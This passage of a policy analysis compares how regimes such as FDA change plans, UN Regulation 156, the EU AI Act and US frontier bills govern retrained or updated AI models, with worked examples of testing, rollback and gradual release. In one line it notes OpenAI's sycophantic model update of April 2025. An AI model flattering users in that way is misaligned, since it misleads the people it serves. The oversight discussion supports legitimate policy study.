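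The medical version of this detector could be software that flags suspicious moles in photographs and is retrained on the paler skin people have in winter. If the maker has an FDA plan that covers retraining on new images, it can release a new version that meets the plan's passing scores. The retrained version would easily pass under a plan that counts only overall sensitivity. It would fail under a plan with a separate margin of 2 percentage points for summer photographs, because a measured loss of 1.5 points on 1,000 images could mean a true loss as large as 2.5 points. It would pass with a 3-point margin. Without a plan, the maker would normally have to file a new application.

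In a car, the detector might look for pedestrians and trigger the emergency brakes. Under UN Regulation 156, the maker records the new version, lists the cars that will get it, and judges whether the old braking test results still cover those cars. It asks the authority for an extension only if it decides that the results may no longer cover them. In China, the maker files the update before releasing it. In the United States, it can send the update to every car overnight, but it may also have to file a recall, because the old version missed 18% of pedestrians in winter. If that was a safety defect, the update is the remedy.

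Under the AI Act, the example could be a camera that closes a road tunnel when it detects a stopped vehicle. From December 2027, the provider needs no new assessment if the first assessment covered the planned winter retraining and the new version stays within the documented limits. If the provider didn't plan the retraining, it has to decide whether the change affects compliance. For this kind of system, it would also carry out any new assessment itself.

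The detector could also be one ability of a general-purpose model that a vendor hosts. The vendor can add the winter images to its training data along with millions of others and release the result as an ordinary new version. Customers may never hear about the images. If the Pentagon is a customer, its target is to have the new version in use within 30 days.

None of these rules limits how many previously correct cases an update may break, although counting them would take little work. The two versions disagree on 175 of the 2,000 images. An expert who needs a minute per image could check those 175 in about three hours, and the maker could attach the 40 new failures to its filing or its internal record.

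### Four designs for three kinds of system

The regimes use four basic designs: freezing the model, approving a range of changes, certifying the process, or releasing the system and correcting it afterward. How well a design works depends mostly on whether anyone can check the system's answers and how much damage a wrong answer does.

| Design | Narrow model with measurable right answers | Model inside a safety-critical machine | General-purpose hosted model |
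|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | Sound at first, then exposed to drift | Best where failures are too rare to measure | Possible only while the vendor keeps the version running |
| Approve a range of changes | Best fit | Good for planned retraining | Possible for one use at a time |
| Certify the process | Weak on its own | Good for records and safe installation, weak on behavior | Useful for the vendor's release procedure |
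| Release and correct | Acceptable if errors are visible and cheap | Harm comes before the correction | Best fit, if the release is gradual |

Freezing a model lets evidence accumulate. Suppose 1,000 machines each run ten hours a day without a serious failure. A model that stays the same for a year builds up 3.65 million hours, enough to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in 1.2 million hours. If the maker replaces the model every month, each version gets only 300,000 hours, enough to show a rate of less than one failure in 100,000 hours. The drawback is that a frozen model can't adapt to drift, and the winter detector would have gone on missing 18% of its targets. Supporters of freezing can answer that the maker should restrict the model to the conditions it was tested in and switch it off when the inputs look different. That works in an airliner with two pilots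 and a backup system, but less well in a hospital that has reorganized its staff around the software and has nobody ready to take over.

Approving a range of changes in advance makes the maker commit to passing scores before it knows the results, so it can't lower a requirement after seeing that the new version missed it. The approach fails when nobody foresaw the useful change, as with the new prediction tasks that were the most common update in the FDA's records. This failure is mild, though, because an unforeseen change goes to ordinary review, which takes time, while the product in use stays as it was. The approach suits narrow models because someone can write down what a right answer is. Most of the experience with it, though still limited, is also with narrow models.

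A regulator that certifies the process can cover every update to every function, including changes nobody foresaw at approval. One audit can cover 40 updates, and no other form of advance approval scales as well. However, a maker can follow a good procedure and still release a model that brakes later in summer. The best remedy is to include test results in the procedure. For example, the authority could require the maker to submit any retrained model that misses more than 2% of the cases its predecessor got right, counted separately for each season. The detector would exceed that limit in summer (25 of 960, or 2.6%) but not in winter (15 of 820, or 1.8%). The authority would then examine the few updates with a measured problem and leave the others to the maker.

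Release and correct produces evidence that no laboratory test can match, because millions of people try the product on cases that testers didn't think of. It also gets improvements to users without delay. But the harm comes before the correction, and the authority may struggle to tell which version caused it, as NHTSA found with Tesla. A gradual release greatly reduces the harm. Suppose people use a hosted model a million times a day and a new version makes a serious error once in 10,000 uses. Releasing it to everyone causes about 100 serious errors a day. Releasing it to 1% of users first causes about one a day, and after three days there is a 95% chance that at least one has happened. The vendor would then discover the fault after about three errors instead of 300.

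That calculation assumes that users notice and report the error and that the vendor can undo the update. Neither assumption holds for a weapon that has attacked the wrong vehicle. A slow decline in performance may never produce an incident that anyone reports, so the vendor should still compare the new version with the old one on stored cases before a gradual release.

Some products don't fit into a single column. Tesla's FSD is a model inside a safety-critical machine, but because one model handles every driving task, it is almost as hard to test exhaustively as a chatbot. Freezing it for years would keep its known errors on the road, and a list of planned changes would be hard to write. The best available combination is probably to freeze each version, compare it with the previous one, and release it to a small part of the fleet before the rest. This takes more work per update than Regulation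 156 requires, but less than RDW's first examination.

A buyer can also make a general-purpose model more like a narrow one by limiting what it is used for. The Pentagon can't list everything a chatbot might do, but a logistics office that uses one only to sort maintenance requests can collect 1,000 past requests with known answers, set a passing score, and keep the old version until the new one reaches that score. The office then relies on the vendor's release procedure only for the model's general behavior. An office that uses the chatbot for everything can't test it this way, so it depends almost entirely on the vendor.

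### What the published proposals share

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 come from different fields and rarely cite each other, but they keep returning to the same parts.

| Part | Where it appears | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed identity for each version | Lugo and Davis, UN Regulation 156 as amended | Maker or vendor |
| A list of changes or results that trigger review | Lugo and Davis, Schnurr, the bills in Congress | Authority writes the list, maker pays for the reviews |
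| Test cases that developers can't see | FDA guidance, Pentagon test rules | Buyer or regulator, perhaps from fees on makers |
| Gradual release | Schnurr, who warns that EU law may treat a trial as a full deployment | Vendor, and the users who wait |
| Rollback | OMB Memorandum M-25-22, Lugo and Davis | Vendor, which passes the cost on to customers |

Version identity takes the least work to establish. A maker needs a checksum for every file that affects the system's behavior and a register that links each version to its training data, settings and test results. This is mostly clerical work if the maker starts with the first version, but nearly impossible if it starts after an accident. Vendors of hosted models may still resist, because a precise public record would show customers every change to the filters and instructions around the model.

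Storing an old version is also cheap, but keeping it ready to use is expensive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which costs about $40 a month at 2 cents per gigabyte. Before the model can answer requests, the vendor has to load it onto a server with perhaps eight large AI chips. At $3 an hour for each chip, one such server costs about $210,000 a year, and a busy service needs many. A clause that only promises to keep a copy would leave users without a working system for days, so a contract should state how long the old version stays ready and how fast the vendor must be able to restore it.

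Keeping the test set with the buyer or regulator makes it harder for developers to tune a model to it, but somebody has to pay for cases, expert labels and regular replacement. Labeling 2,000 cases at ten minutes each would take experts about 333 hours, or roughly $33,000 at $100 an hour. That is a minor expense for a carmaker but a serious one for a medical software company with ten hospital customers, which would have to charge each over $3,000 per round of testing. Several companies with similar products could share a regulator's test set, but each round would reveal a little about it to all of them. Cases that need a biopsy or a live exercise cost far more, and for those the regulator will probably have to accept smaller sets and wider margins.

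Triggers can be based on the kind of change or on measured results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published safety policies. The policies it studied set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon, and commit the company to testing whether its models are getting close to them. These triggers apply however the company produced the new version, so it can't avoid them by calling a change routine. But they work only if the company tests often enough, and they cover catastrophic abilities rather than ordinary errors, so a buyer worried about errors involving pedestrians in summer has to write its own trigger.

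Gradual release delays improvements for most users. While the new detector runs in 1% of cars, drivers in the other 99% keep a version that misses more pedestrians in winter. A maker can shorten the wait by starting where the old version does worst, but it then learns less about how the new one performs in summer.

### Updated versions in the US frontier bills

Bills in Congress on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have to deal with updates that reach a vendor's customers all at once. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the U.S. House in July, would require a developer to publish a report on a frontier model that is new or includes a "substantial modification." The report would be due no later than the release, so nobody outside the company would need to see it in advance. Violations would cost up to $1 million each, and every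 further day would count as a separate violation.

The July text defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. Retraining isn't among them, so a vendor that replaced the weights but sold the model under the same name and in the same way could argue that its deployment hadn't changed. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would probably have needed no report. The regulator could narrow this gap in its criteria for the term, which it would have 180 days after enactment to write. Until then, the developer's own safety framework would describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found a similar reporting duty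 in another federal draft from June.

The bill instead counts fine-tuning toward the compute threshold for frontier models. A model crosses that threshold if its original training and any later fine-tuning by the developer together used more than 10^26 operations. Many small updates can therefore push a model over the line, which the EU's one-third test for modifiers doesn't account for. On one reading, a small company that fine-tunes another developer's huge open model would also inherit the original compute and become a frontier developer. A 2025 draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball settles that point explicitly by making whoever fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model the developer of the result.

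The FRONTIER Act relies on continuing oversight as well as reports. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organization, which would report on their safety practices at least every six months. According to **The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office**, the July version also included emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company. Such an order could stop a bad update however the law classified it, but only after someone recognized the danger.

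Other bills would require developers to deal with the government before releasing a model. Under S. 5061, the Secure AI Act, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The agency couldn't refuse approval or order changes. An executive order already invites companies to submit models up to 30 days before release. If the NSA shared its results, the Pentagon could start its own comparison early and have 51 days instead of 30 to meet its fielding target. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, is stricter. Developers would have to comply with a federal evaluation program before deploying an advanced system, or pay at least $1 million a day.

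Two proposals from early December 2026 go furthest. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use, and let the commerce secretary block a release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues compare how the bills treat new models but don't discuss updates to approved ones. Those updates would raise the same problem for a licensing law that Allen raised about weapons. If each new version needs approval, six companies that update their models every two weeks would need 156 approvals a year, or three a week. If an approval covers every version released under the same name, the vendor can change almost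 everything about the model without a new approval.

The second possibility has already occurred in federal practice. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then got clearance for a broad launch in July 2026. The public announcements named the model but included no rule for later changes to it.

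How much any of these checks can do will depend on the evaluator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would make evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, mandatory before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Evaluating every update would make keeping up harder. A law could instead have the evaluator test new base models in full and run a standard automated comparison on later versions, with a full evaluation only if the comparison showed a loss of safeguards or a jump in dangerous abilities. Developers would have to give the evaluator access to both the old and new versions and keep the old one running until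 the comparison was finished.
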